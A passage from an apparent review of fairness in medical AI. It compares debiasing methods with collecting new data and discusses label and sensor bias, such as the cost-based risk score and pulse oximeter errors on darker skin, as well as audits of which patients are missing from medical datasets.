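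The methods may still help, because a test based on average ranks across ten datasets can miss modest improvements, especially when it compares so many algorithms. The highest-ranked method for worst-group and overall AUC was SWAD, which averages the network's coefficients over many points in training and ignores patients' groups. A hospital that judged models only by the gap between groups could reject one that was better for every group. Zong and colleagues noticed that methods like SWAD sometimes improved results for every group but widened the gap, because the better-served group gained more.

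Changing how the final model is chosen was simpler and worked better. Developers usually train many versions of a model with different settings and keep the one with the best overall score. Keeping the one with the highest AUC for its worst-performing group instead significantly improved worst-group performance without significantly lowering overall AUC. This takes almost no extra work, but a team needs enough patients from each group to tell which version is best.

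Reviews of individual studies report more favorable results. Huang, Galal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, found eight studies that tried to reduce racial bias, and each succeeded by its own measure. In a model of postpartum depression, for instance, reweighting reduced a 19-point difference in the share of cases caught to 2 points. But each team chose its own data and measure, and a method that does well on one dataset may not be a good general choice.

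Zong and colleagues suggest that many methods fail because each targets one cause of a performance gap between groups, while real datasets combine several. Resampling can compensate for having too few patients in a group but cannot correct wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues asked a radiologist to check 1,200 MIMIC reports that software had labelled as showing no abnormality, and the radiologist agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. The labels were least accurate for patients over 80, for whom the models also did badly. Making a model agree equally well with these labels in every age group might therefore not make it equally accurate.

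### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

More recent work suggests that some debiasing methods seemed successful earlier because they were compared with weak baselines. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared debiasing methods on seven image datasets, two of them collections of skin lesions. The baseline was an ordinary model, carefully tuned by trying different learning rates and optimization methods. Under the paper's no-harm rule, a debiased model fully succeeded only if no group did worse than with this baseline.

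Most of the specialised methods did not reliably beat that ordinary model. A form of data augmentation did consistently narrow gaps without reducing accuracy. Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of its images, such as rotated or recoloured ones. These conclusions are only indirect evidence about medical images, because they cover all seven datasets, most of which contain ordinary photographs, often of faces.

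Tan, Hu and Zhang also tested large vision-language models, which answer written questions about images and learn from far larger and more varied collections than any hospital has. These models were more accurate on average than networks trained for a single task, but their gaps were about as large. Larger versions were not much fairer than smaller ones. More training data and more variety therefore did not remove the gaps, although little of that data probably consisted of medical records from the patients whom medical datasets leave out.

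*Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes evidence that many foundation models for microscope slides encode how particular hospitals stain their slides more strongly than the type of tissue or cancer. Debiasing by race or sex would not necessarily remove this kind of shortcut.

### Fairness at another hospital

Debiasing that works where developers tested it may fail elsewhere. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC's chest X-rays, covering four labels, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods. When ordinary models were used to detect an enlarged heart, their false negative rates differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group DRO and adversarial training closed this gap with a similar AUC. In adversarial training,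 a second network is trained to predict the patient's group from the first network's internal numbers, while the first is trained to make those predictions fail.

This result is partly compatible with Zhang and colleagues' findings, although it looks more favourable. A model can equalise missed cases between groups by raising all of one group's scores, which has much the same effect as lowering the threshold for that group. The ranking within the group stays the same, but the predicted risks become less accurate. Among the models for recognising a healthy X-ray, those with smaller gaps in error between age groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration (correlation −0.85).

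Yang, Zhang and colleagues then tested the networks on five other X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a higher AUC in Boston also had a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness carried over much less reliably. In 5 of 16 combinations of label and patient grouping, the networks with the smallest fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In 3 more, smaller gaps in Boston were only weakly associated with smaller gaps elsewhere.

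At Stanford, one model trained on CheXpert wrongly classified ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, it made this error 3.2 percentage points more often for women than for men, because the error rate had risen by 3.9 points for women and only 0.8 for men.

Choosing the network whose internal numbers contained the least information about a patient's group led to smaller gaps outside Boston than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Adversarial training also did best of the six methods on this measure. It risks making a network less accurate, since the penalty that Alloula and colleagues used to stop a network separating groups lowered its accuracy by almost 6 points. Yang, Zhang and colleagues limited this risk by considering only networks whose AUC was close to that of the best ordinary one.

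Debiasing carried over to new hospitals better in a British study of COVID-19 screening. In *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning*, Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023) trained models on emergency patients in Oxford and tested them at three other hospital trusts. They set each model to catch about 90% of infected patients and measured how much that share varied between ethnic groups. The first three columns of figures show this variation as a standard deviation in percentage points, and the last shows the share of uninfected patients in Portsmouth who were wrongly flagged as infected.

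| Model | Portsmouth | Birmingham | Bedfordshire | False alarms, Portsmouth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 6.6 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 36.9% |
| Neural network, reweighted | 5.6 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.0% |
| Adversarial training | 5.0 | 7.2 | under 0.1 | 40.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.7 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 48.8% |
| Decision trees | 13.3 | 10.6 | 10.7 | 46.8% |
| Decision trees, reweighted | 21.4 | 15.5 | 14.6 | 40.3% |

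The reinforcement-learning model was trained with rewards designed to narrow the differences between ethnic groups. Its results varied less between groups than the ordinary neural network's at all three trusts, but in Portsmouth it wrongly flagged almost half of the uninfected patients as infected. Reweighting hardly helped the neural network and made the decision trees' results more uneven at every trust. Judging by the width of the confidence intervals, Bedfordshire had only about 140 infected patients, divided among several ethnic groups, so its figures are the least reliable.

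### A model that is better for a disadvantaged group

Parity tests treat a gap in either direction as a failure. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, argue that a hospital may sometimes use an "affirmative algorithm", a model that works better for a disadvantaged group.

Grote and Keeling use the example of a model that Pierson and colleagues developed to estimate knee pain from X-rays. Doctors usually grade arthritic knees on a scale developed in the 1960s in a white British population, and this scale explains little of the extra pain that Black patients report. Pierson and colleagues trained their model on patients' own pain scores, from a group that was 20% Black, and it explained much more of this pain. They acknowledged that the model might be biased against white patients. Nobody had shown this, but Grote and Keeling assume it for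 the sake of argument. They suppose that the doctor is right about 70% of Black patients and 90% of white patients, and that these figures are reversed for the model.

The model would fail a test of equal accuracy. But patients receive a doctor's decision, and Grote and Keeling argue that this final decision is what has to be fair. They consider several ways of combining the two judgements:

- If the doctor usually defers to the model, the final decisions are unfair to white patients.
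- If the doctor and the model average their pain scores, Grote and Keeling expect about 80% accuracy for both groups.
- If the model assesses Black patients and the doctor assesses white patients, accuracy is about 90% for both. Grote and Keeling reject this arrangement because it is degrading to send only Black patients to a machine, and because the doctor would have no reason to improve.
- If both assess every patient, and the doctor defers when unsure and the model is confident, accuracy could again be about 90% for both groups. This takes more of the doctor's time and still leaves the doctor's own bias in place.

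They therefore suggest that the model should also be used to teach doctors, by highlighting the parts of the X-ray on which it bases its estimate, while doctors continue to assess some Black patients themselves under supervision.

In the same example, levelling down could mean reducing the model's accuracy for Black patients to 70%. The model would then pass the parity test, but neither doctors nor the model would assess Black patients well.

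The argument is weakest on how people behave. Grote and Keeling cite an experiment on criminal justice in which people given a computer's risk scores tended to adjust them upwards for Black defendants and downwards for white ones. Doctors might likewise trust the model least for the patients it would help most. The 90% figure also depends on doctors recognising when they are likely to be wrong, and on the model reliably estimating when it is. And if the extra pain is caused by something outside the knee, such as stress or physically demanding work, a model that sends more Black patients for surgery could harm them. The argument is a good reason not to reject a model on a parity test alone, but a hospital would still have to measure the final decisions.

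### Copied, synthetic and new patients

Resampling only repeats patients who are already in the dataset. Many of the benchmarks include it and are therefore sometimes taken as evidence about data as well as algorithms, but it does not show the effect of collecting data from new patients. Suppose 30 of 100 women who had a heart attack had no chest pain. The estimate of 30% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. If each record is repeated so that it appears nine times, the dataset has 900 rows but the same 100 women, so the margin is still about 9 points. Records of 900 different women would reduce it to about 3.

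Zhang and colleagues, Zong and colleagues, and Tan, Hu and Zhang all compared ways of using a fixed set of patients. Their disappointing results for debiasing therefore do not show that adding new patients would work better, nor does a failure of resampling show that recruitment would fail. Evidence about adding patients has to come from experiments that change who is in the training set, such as the one by Larrazabal and colleagues.

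Data augmentation adds a little more than copying does. Rotating a photograph of a mole helps the network learn that a mole's angle does not matter, but it adds no information about moles on people who were never photographed.

Developers can also add synthetic patients to the data instead of copying real ones. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces artificial images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones, until the artificial images become hard to detect. Suppose a hospital has many eye images from light-skinned patients with diabetic eye disease, but mostly healthy images from dark-skinned patients. A generator might combine the two and produce images of diseased eyes with darker backgrounds. If the disease looks the same in both groups, these images can teach the model something that copying could not. Otherwise, the model will learn the wrong signs of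 disease for dark-skinned patients.

One study in Huang and colleagues' review used synthetic images to narrow a gap in the diagnosis of diabetic eye disease between lighter- and darker-skinned patients. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* mentions a model whose AUC on outside data rose from 0.836 to 0.933 with synthetic images. That is a large improvement, but an overall AUC does not show which patients benefited. Checking whether synthetic images help dark-skinned patients still requires real images from them, though perhaps hundreds instead of the thousands needed for training.

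### Comparing new data with debiasing at equal cost

A fair comparison would give two teams the same budget, one to recruit patients and the other to adjust the model, and test both models' worst-group performance on the same new patients. None of these benchmarks does this. Huang and colleagues list reweighting, combined datasets and synthetic images side by side, but the results cover different diseases and use different measures. In their example of combined data, a model trained on both African and Caucasian patients identified burns with 99.5% accuracy, while models trained on one population and tested on the other reached only 83.4% and 87.5%. This supports training on both populations, but it does not show the cost or how debiasing would have compared. Tan, Shen and Chen's experiments came closer because they tested other hospitals' records with and without recalibration, but they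 did not measure costs either.

Researchers' reliance on existing data helps explain this. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) covers 467 papers. All of them used existing data, and 66% used only public datasets. Running ten algorithms on a public dataset is easier than recruiting another thousand patients, which is slow and expensive. Researchers could simulate recruitment by withholding part of a large dataset and releasing its records at a set price per patient.

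Debiasing probably lowers error more than collecting new data does on a small budget, and less on a large one. On the earlier learning curve, a model trained on 400 patients from group B is wrong for about 24% of that group. Suppose that each new patient costs $100, and that debiasing costs $2,000 and lowers the error by one percentage point. For $2,000, the hospital could instead recruit 20 patients, which would lower the error by only about a quarter of a point. For $120,000, it could recruit 1,200 patients and lower the error by 5 points, whereas spending that much on debiasing might achieve little beyond the first point. These figures are invented, but the pattern is likely to be common, because debiasing costs little to start and further work on it soon stops lowering the error.

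Debiasing costs little. Zong and colleagues used about one hour of graphics-processor time per model. Recruiting new patients costs far more, but if the data is shared, many teams can use the same records for many models. With debiasing, each team has to debias its own model and check it again at each hospital. A hospital can also do both, starting with debiasing while it recruits patients.

For very rare groups, collecting enough data within one country may be impossible. If only 200 people in a country have a particular disease, and 20 of them belong to a minority, no recruitment drive can find thousands more. Debiasing is then one of the few options left, along with using records from abroad, but it is also least dependable for groups this small. If a model misses 5 of the 20 patients, its actual false negative rate for the group could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to almost 50%,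 so the hospital would hardly know how far to lower the group's threshold.

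## Studies of tools and devices in use: when the records are wrong

Recruiting more patients and debiasing a model both depend on correct records. A model trained on data that includes every group in exactly the right proportions can still learn something false about one of them, which is the strongest objection to the view that fairness mainly requires data from missing patients.

People who call for representative data often acknowledge other sources of bias. Ibrahim, Charlson and Neill (2020), in *Big Data Analytics and the Struggle for Equity in Health Care*, want data that represent the whole population, but they also list biased stand-ins for the outcome among the causes of unfair algorithms. Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine*, recommend large, representative datasets. One of the failures they list is a health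 risk score whose bias such a dataset would not have prevented.

### A tool that predicted cost instead of illness

US health systems use risk scores to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, commercial tools score about 200 million people a year for this purpose. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools, with data on its inputs, its scores and the later health of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

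Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

To estimate how many patients this affected, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among the patients the hospital would automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

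The tool did not use race as an input. Its bias came from its label, which was each patient's medical costs over the next year, used as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. They had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency care and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to discrimination and mistrust between patients and doctors.

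Adding more Black patients to the same data would not have corrected the bias. Suppose that people with four chronic conditions cost $10,000 a year if they are white and $8,200 if they are Black. With a few hundred Black patients, a developer might estimate their average cost at anywhere from $7,000 to $9,400. With 100,000, the estimate would be very close to $8,200, but cost would still be the wrong measure of need. The manufacturer later repeated the analysis on its own national dataset of 3,695,943 patients and found the same bias, so a small sample was not the cause.

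Standard fairness tests would also have missed the problem, because a developer who checked calibration against cost would have found the tool roughly fair. As Loftus, Russell and colleagues point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), calibration and equalized odds both compare predictions with the recorded outcome, so a model can satisfy either one while preserving a bias in that outcome.

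### Replacing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same patients and the same kinds of inputs, changing only the outcome each model predicted. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
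|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The group's share of all costs fell from 16.5% to 12.1%, which would be a loss for an insurer that cared only about finding expensive patients. But predicting illness is closer to the purpose of a programme meant to manage chronic illness.

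The researchers also worked with the manufacturer on a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. In the national dataset, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The new label cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some of that improvement was to be expected, because the test counted illnesses and the new label included a measure of health. The result doesn't show whether any patient became healthier.

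Doctors had corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the most predicted illness at each score would have given 26.9%.

This case partly supports the data-first view. The remedy was a change to the data and required no special fairness algorithm. But the hospital didn't need to collect data from new patients, because it already had the diagnoses and test results needed for a better label.

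### Sensors that misread darker skin

Errors in the inputs can be harder to repair than a badly chosen label. A pulse oximeter estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen, by shining light through a finger and measuring the light that gets through. Melanin absorbs some of the light, and the device tends to overestimate oxygen saturation in people with darker skin.

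Part of the cause is unrepresentative data. Makers have typically calibrated the devices on mostly light-skinned people, according to *How a biased medical device is widening the racial health gap*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Because the gap is in these calibration studies, a hospital that later adds Black patients to its training set adds more of the same faulty readings.

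Researchers can measure the error by comparing the oximeter with an arterial blood gas test, which measures oxygen directly but requires drawing blood from an artery. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* (Wong, Charpignon and colleagues, 2021) compared the two in 87,971 hospital encounters. It looked for patients with hidden, or occult, hypoxaemia, defined as a true saturation below 88% when the oximeter showed 88% or more.

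| Group | Encounters with a blood gas test | Tested encounters with missed low oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| White | 5.6% | 4.9% |
| Asian | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| Black | 2.8% | 6.9% |
| Hispanic | 1.9% | 6.0% |

About half of these encounters came from eICU and two versions of MIMIC, which are shared intensive-care datasets. The rest came from Emory Healthcare and Grady Memorial, two health systems whose records are not open.

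Other studies have found larger differences. Wong and colleagues describe an earlier study by Sjoding and colleagues in which missed low oxygen was almost three times as common in Black patients as in white patients. That study looked only at oximeter readings between 92% and 96%, which may explain some of the difference. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* found missed low oxygen in 9.6% of Black children's readings and 5.8% of white children's. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of veterans on general wards, also found more missed low oxygen in Black patients. It mentions a study that found no significant racial difference but included only 19 Black adults.

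The evidence that missed low oxygen harms patients is weaker. In Wong and colleagues' data, 20.6% of Black patients with missed low oxygen died in hospital, compared with 14.7% of other Black patients. For white patients, the figures were 26.1% and 15.0%. The association remained after adjusting for age, sex and organ failure, but patients with failing lungs were also more likely to have misleading readings, and the adjustment may not fully account for this. A systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, concluded that missed low oxygen is likely more common in Black patients, but found too little evidence for firm conclusions about disparities in its clinical effects.

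### From the sensor to the model

The error can enter a prediction model through its inputs. Suppose a hospital trains a model to warn staff when a patient is about to deteriorate. A Black patient and a white patient both have a true oxygen saturation of 91%, but the oximeter shows 94% for the Black patient and 91% for the white patient. If the model has learned mostly from white patients that 94% is fairly safe, it will estimate a lower risk for the Black patient and may not alert staff.

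Data from more Black patients could help in this case. If the model predicts death, which hospitals record reliably, and has race or skin tone as an input, it can learn that an oxygen reading of 94% is more dangerous for Black patients than for white patients. Wong and colleagues found that white patients with a reading of 94% had a 5% risk of hidden low oxygen, while Black and Hispanic patients had the same risk at 97%.

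This correction would be incomplete, since race is only a rough guide to skin colour. Black patients' true oxygen levels also varied more around any given reading, and collecting data from more patients would not remove that extra noise. *Machine learning based algorithms to impute PaO2 from SpO2 values* tested models that estimate the oxygen in arterial blood from oximeter readings. The neural network's typical error was about 5% larger for Black patients than for white patients.

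Adding more patients to a dataset cannot correct labels that come from faulty readings. In sleep apnoea, breathing repeatedly weakens or stops during sleep, and doctors often count only the episodes in which blood oxygen falls by at least 4 percentage points. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports a study by Azarbarzin and colleagues of two groups of research volunteers. Among breathing episodes detected by airflow sensors, the proportion with a fall in oxygen large enough to count was 21% lower in Black than in white participants in one group and 20% lower in the other.

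The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) notes that differences in accuracy between light and dark skin are greatest at low oxygen levels. Suppose a patient's oxygen really falls from 96% to 91%, and the device reads 1 point too high at the start and 3 points too high at the end. It shows a fall from 97% to 94%, which is too small to count. An oximeter that read 2 points too high at every level would still show the full 5-point fall.

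Azarbarzin and colleagues also scored the episodes by how the heart rate responded, and found no comparable racial difference. In Black participants, the heart-rate score was associated with later heart disease or death, while the oxygen-based scores were not significantly associated with either. This suggests the oxygen-based scores miss real disease. A model trained to predict those scores would underestimate the severity of sleep apnoea in Black patients.

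The error can also reach a model through doctors' decisions. *Clinician behavior when skin tone affects test results* (Alsan, Einav and colleagues, 2026) used records of 3.5 million emergency visits to US veterans' hospitals. The oximeter overestimates Black patients' oxygen, so they should on average need more follow-up than white patients with the same reading. They received less, including less supplemental oxygen, according to SIEPR. A model that learned from these records to predict who will receive oxygen would therefore underestimate Black patients' need for it, even if every treatment were recorded correctly.

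### The regulatory response up to 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has known about the problem for years but has been slow to change its rules. It warned patients and doctors in February 2021 that skin pigmentation could affect oximeter readings, then held expert meetings in 2022 and 2024. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on how makers should test and label new oximeters. Such guidance is only a recommendation, even when final. Healthcare Dive reported that in the draft the FDA also asks makers to check whether oximeters already on the market perform differently across skin tones, and that it plans to list online those labelled as performing equally well.

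The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. In *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, Taylor (2026) reports that finalising it is among the agency's second-tier priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, meaning the FDA will do so if resources permit.

Some makers have acted ahead of the guidance. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, July 2026) reports a typical error of 1.6 percentage points across diverse skin tones, but a single figure cannot show whether the error is larger for people with dark skin. Medtronic has also announced FDA clearance for an oximeter system that it designed to be more consistent across skin tones.

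Better sensors will not correct old records. MIMIC and eICU will still contain readings from the older devices, and a developer who combines those readings with new data will have two different patterns of error in the same measurement.

### Patients whom doctors do not test

A record may also be wrong because nobody looked for the disease. Most datasets have no label for patients who are ill but undiagnosed, so developers usually count a patient without a diagnosis as healthy. If doctors test one group less often, that group will appear healthier than it is.

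Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups have a disease. Doctors test 80% of the ill people in group A and 40% of those in group B, and the test is always right.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actually ill | 100 | 100 |
| Ill and diagnosed | 80 | 40 |
| Ill but recorded as healthy | 20 | 60 |
| Recorded disease rate | 8% | 4% |

A model trained on these records predicts half as much disease in group B as in group A. Adding another 9,000 people from group B would not change this. The dataset would then include 1,000 ill people from group B, but doctors would have diagnosed only 400 of them, so the recorded rate would still be 4%.

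As with the mislabelled chest X-rays, even a perfect model would look unfair when tested against these records. Its false positive rate would appear to be 2.2% in group A (20 of 920 people) and 6.3% in group B (60 of 960). A developer who tried to equalise those rates might raise the threshold for group B, and the model would then miss people who were ill.

Using the model could worsen the records that the next model learns from. If the hospital uses the model's predictions to help decide whom to test, it will test even fewer people in group B and find even less of their disease.

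The blood gas tests in Wong and colleagues' study suggest that unequal testing is common. White patients' encounters included the test twice as often as Black patients' encounters, although the two groups had similar scores for lung and circulatory failure. Pooling several sources may explain part of the difference, because intensive-care units use the test often and MIMIC's intensive-care patients are mostly white, while Emory and Grady supplied data from all their wards. The veterans' study is stronger evidence of unequal follow-up because it compared emergency department patients with the same oximeter reading.

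Unequal testing also affects the oximeter studies, since they can measure the error only in patients who had a blood test. If doctors order the test for Black patients only when they look very ill, the measured rates may not apply to Black patients in general. Obermeyer and colleagues' better label, a count of chronic conditions, has a similar weakness because it includes only conditions that doctors have diagnosed. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the true gap at equal scores is larger than 26%.

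Researchers can detect this problem by testing a random sample from each group, whether or not doctors suspect the disease. In the example, testing 200 people from group B would find about 20 who are ill. That gives an estimate of 10%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, which is precise enough to show that the recorded rate of 4% is too low. Collecting 9,000 more routine records would not reveal this, because they would repeat the same error.

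### A better label and a more diverse training set

Pierson and colleagues' 2021 knee-pain model, the basis of Grote and Keeling's example, shows what can happen when researchers change both the label and the patients. The model is a neural network that learned from patients' own pain scores instead of radiologists' grades. Pierson and colleagues found that the grades explained 9% of the difference in pain between Black and white patients, while the network's scores explained 43%. If Black patients reported 10 points more pain on average, for example, the difference would be 9.1 points between Black and white patients with the same grade and 5.7 points between those with the same network score.

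A network that copied the radiologists' grades perfectly would still have explained only 9% of the racial gap in knee pain, however many Black patients were in its training set. But Pierson and colleagues trained their network on patients' reported pain instead, and they traced much of its advantage over the grades to the racial and socioeconomic diversity of the training set. This makes sense if some painful features are more common in the knees of Black or poorer patients, because a network needs enough examples of a feature to learn that it is linked to pain.

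A network might recognise race from a knee X-ray, as Lee and colleagues' classifier did from heart scans, and predict more pain for every Black patient. That would explain part of the racial difference in pain without measuring any damage to the knee. But recognising race could not help it rank pain among Black patients alone, so its accuracy within one racial group is better evidence that it has found something in the knee.

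Reported pain is also an imperfect label, because people describe the same pain differently. But it does not depend on whether a doctor believed the patient or how much treatment the patient could get.

### Recording and sharing what would expose an error

Anyone planning a dataset therefore has to choose what to measure as carefully as whom to recruit. For the errors described here, it would help to record the model of each sensor, whether each patient was tested as well as the result, and patients' own accounts of their symptoms. A small number of accurate reference measurements from every group, such as blood gas tests, would let researchers check the cheaper measurements that everyone receives.

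Researchers outside the organisation that built a tool also need access to this information. The manufacturer of the care-management tool could have compared scores with illness in its own data, but it confirmed the bias only after Obermeyer and colleagues found it and contacted the company. They found it because a hospital let them see patients' scores, costs and health together. Those records were too sensitive to publish, so the researchers released their code and a synthetic dataset that imitates the real one. Outsiders therefore do not always need open data, but a researcher without a partner hospital could not have done this audit.

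Much of the evidence of oximeter errors came from open data. Hospitals had recorded oximeter readings and blood gas results during routine care, and MIMIC and eICU made both available to researchers. Without the blood gas results, researchers could still have built models from the oximeter readings, but they could not have discovered from those datasets that the readings were wrong.

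## Surveys of existing datasets: which patients are missing

Researchers must identify the missing patients before anyone can recruit them, and they do this by auditing datasets. They gather every dataset of one kind that they can find, then record where each came from and which patients it includes. These audits have found that some groups are absent from the data. For many datasets, nobody can tell which groups are missing, because the people who made them did not record which groups the patients belonged to.

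### How an audit works

Khan, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A global review of publicly available datasets for ophthalmological imaging*, looked for every public dataset of eye images. Their search of MEDLINE, an index of medical research, returned 3,542 articles, of which they read 1,181 in full. They also checked the first ten pages of results from Google and from Google's dataset search engine, because some datasets are released without an article. After they removed duplicates and datasets that did not qualify, 140 datasets remained.

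They then tried to download each one. They could not get 27 supposedly open datasets, for reasons such as a dead link or an unanswered email. Another 19 required a licence, a committee's approval or, in one case, a payment of £2,250 plus tax. For the remaining 94, the researchers recorded the country, the diseases, the camera and the number of patients. They also checked whether the documentation gave patients' age, sex and ethnicity, either individually or as a summary for the whole dataset.

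Double counting is a common problem. Wen, Khan and colleagues (2021) found in *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets* that all 1,512 images from one 2018 competition reappeared in the 2019 competition, so they traced images back to their original collections before counting them.

An auditor who knows a dataset's make-up still needs something to compare it with. Whitney (2023) compared MIDRC, an open collection of medical images that began during the COVID-19 pandemic, with both the US census and official counts of COVID-19 cases. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon distance:

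distance = √(½ Σ p·log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q·log₂(q/m))

Here p is a group's share of the dataset, q is its share of the comparison population, m is the average of the two, and Σ is the sum over all groups. The distance is 0 if every share matches and 1 if the dataset and the population have no group in common. If a dataset is 90% white and 10% Black and the population is 70% white and 30% Black, the distance is about 0.22.

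Whether a group is underrepresented in a dataset can depend on the population used for comparison. If a disease is twice as common in one group as in the rest of the population, a dataset that matches the census has too few of that group's patients compared with the people who have the disease. Data for a screening tool should resemble everyone who will be screened, and data for a tool that helps choose treatment should resemble the people who are ill.

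### Eyes and skin

The 94 datasets that Khan and colleagues surveyed held 507,724 images. Of these datasets, 34 came from Europe, 25 from Asia, 16 from North America, two from South America and one from sub-Saharan Africa. The researchers found none from 172 countries, where 45% of the world's people live.

Even that figure overstates coverage, because a country counts as covered if it has a single dataset, however small. Most of the datasets (68 of 94) had fewer than 1,000 images, and the three largest contained more than half of all the images.

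Some diseases were also underrepresented. Diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration dominated the collections, although together they cause about 15% of the world's blindness. Cataracts, trachoma and refractive errors cause 53%, but Khan and colleagues found only four datasets that covered cataracts, one that covered trachoma and three that covered refractive errors. One reason is that doctors photograph these conditions less often in ordinary care, so there may be no images to share.

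More eye images have probably become available since the earlier audit. *Publication of Datasets, a Step toward Advancing Data Science* describes a 2023 search by another team, which found 120 accessible datasets of retinal photographs, compared with 54 in the audit. The two teams searched differently, so some of the increase may not be new data.

For skin cancer, Wen and colleagues found 21 open datasets with 106,950 images. Only 14 of the datasets reported a country of origin. Of these, 11 came entirely from Europe, North America and Oceania, and none came from Africa.

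Dermatologists often describe skin with the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, the palest, to type VI, the darkest. Wen and colleagues could find the skin type for only 2,436 images. Of these, ten showed type V skin and one showed type VI. Of the 1,585 images with information on ethnicity, none came from a person of African, Afro-Caribbean or South Asian background.

More recent work suggests that skin tone labelling has improved little. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, identified 35 public datasets, only three of which included skin tone.

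### States and countries

Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020), in *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*, examined where in the United States the patients in training data come from. They collected 74 studies from 2015 to 2019 that had trained a diagnostic algorithm on US patients, and could link 56 of them to at least one state. California appeared in 22 studies, Massachusetts in 15, New York in 14 and Pennsylvania, the next most common, in five. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, 71% of these studies used patients from at least one of the top three states, and about 60% used patients only from those three. Together, the three states have about a fifth of the US population.

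Thirty-four states, including Florida, did not appear. But the other 18 studies used only multistate groups of patients, often from national research programmes, and some of those patients may have lived in the 34 states. Location is also only a rough guide to who the patients are, since a hospital in Los Angeles may treat a more varied population than most. Kaushal and colleagues worry about regional differences in diet, climate and exposure to chemicals, but they did not test whether models trained in California fail in Florida.

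For Latin America, *A scoping review of the landscape of health-related open datasets* (Restrepo, Quion and colleagues, 2023) started with 700 papers and kept 141, which used 61 datasets. Of the 141 papers, 54 used DATASUS, the data service of Brazil's public health system. Many of the other datasets came from global sources such as the World Bank and Google Maps.

Restrepo and colleagues report that most of the datasets contain only totals for cities or whole countries. They give the share as 88.7%, but elsewhere they use the same figure for the share of papers that analysed tabular data, so the exact share is uncertain. Totals can show that heart disease kills more people in one city than in another, but a model that predicts which patient will have a heart attack needs individual records.

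The paper also goes too far in concluding that the region has no open clinical dataset and too few images for research in radiology or ophthalmology. Its own list includes de-identified records of Brazilian hospital admissions and 1,229 skin images from a leprosy project. Its search also missed data that the other auditors had found, including two Brazilian collections of 1,077 and 520 eye images listed by Khan and colleagues, and 2,298 Brazilian skin photographs listed by Wen and colleagues. Restrepo and colleagues anticipate this kind of objection, arguing that a dataset has to be findable to be useful. That is reasonable, but a dataset that is hard to find needs a better catalogue, which costs far less than recruiting patients.

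Worldwide audits show that medical datasets come heavily from a few countries. *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities* examined a sample of clinical AI papers from 2019 and found that 40.8% of their data sources came from the United States and 13.7% from China. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* (2026) cites a review of 110 MRI datasets that found none from a low- or middle-income country.

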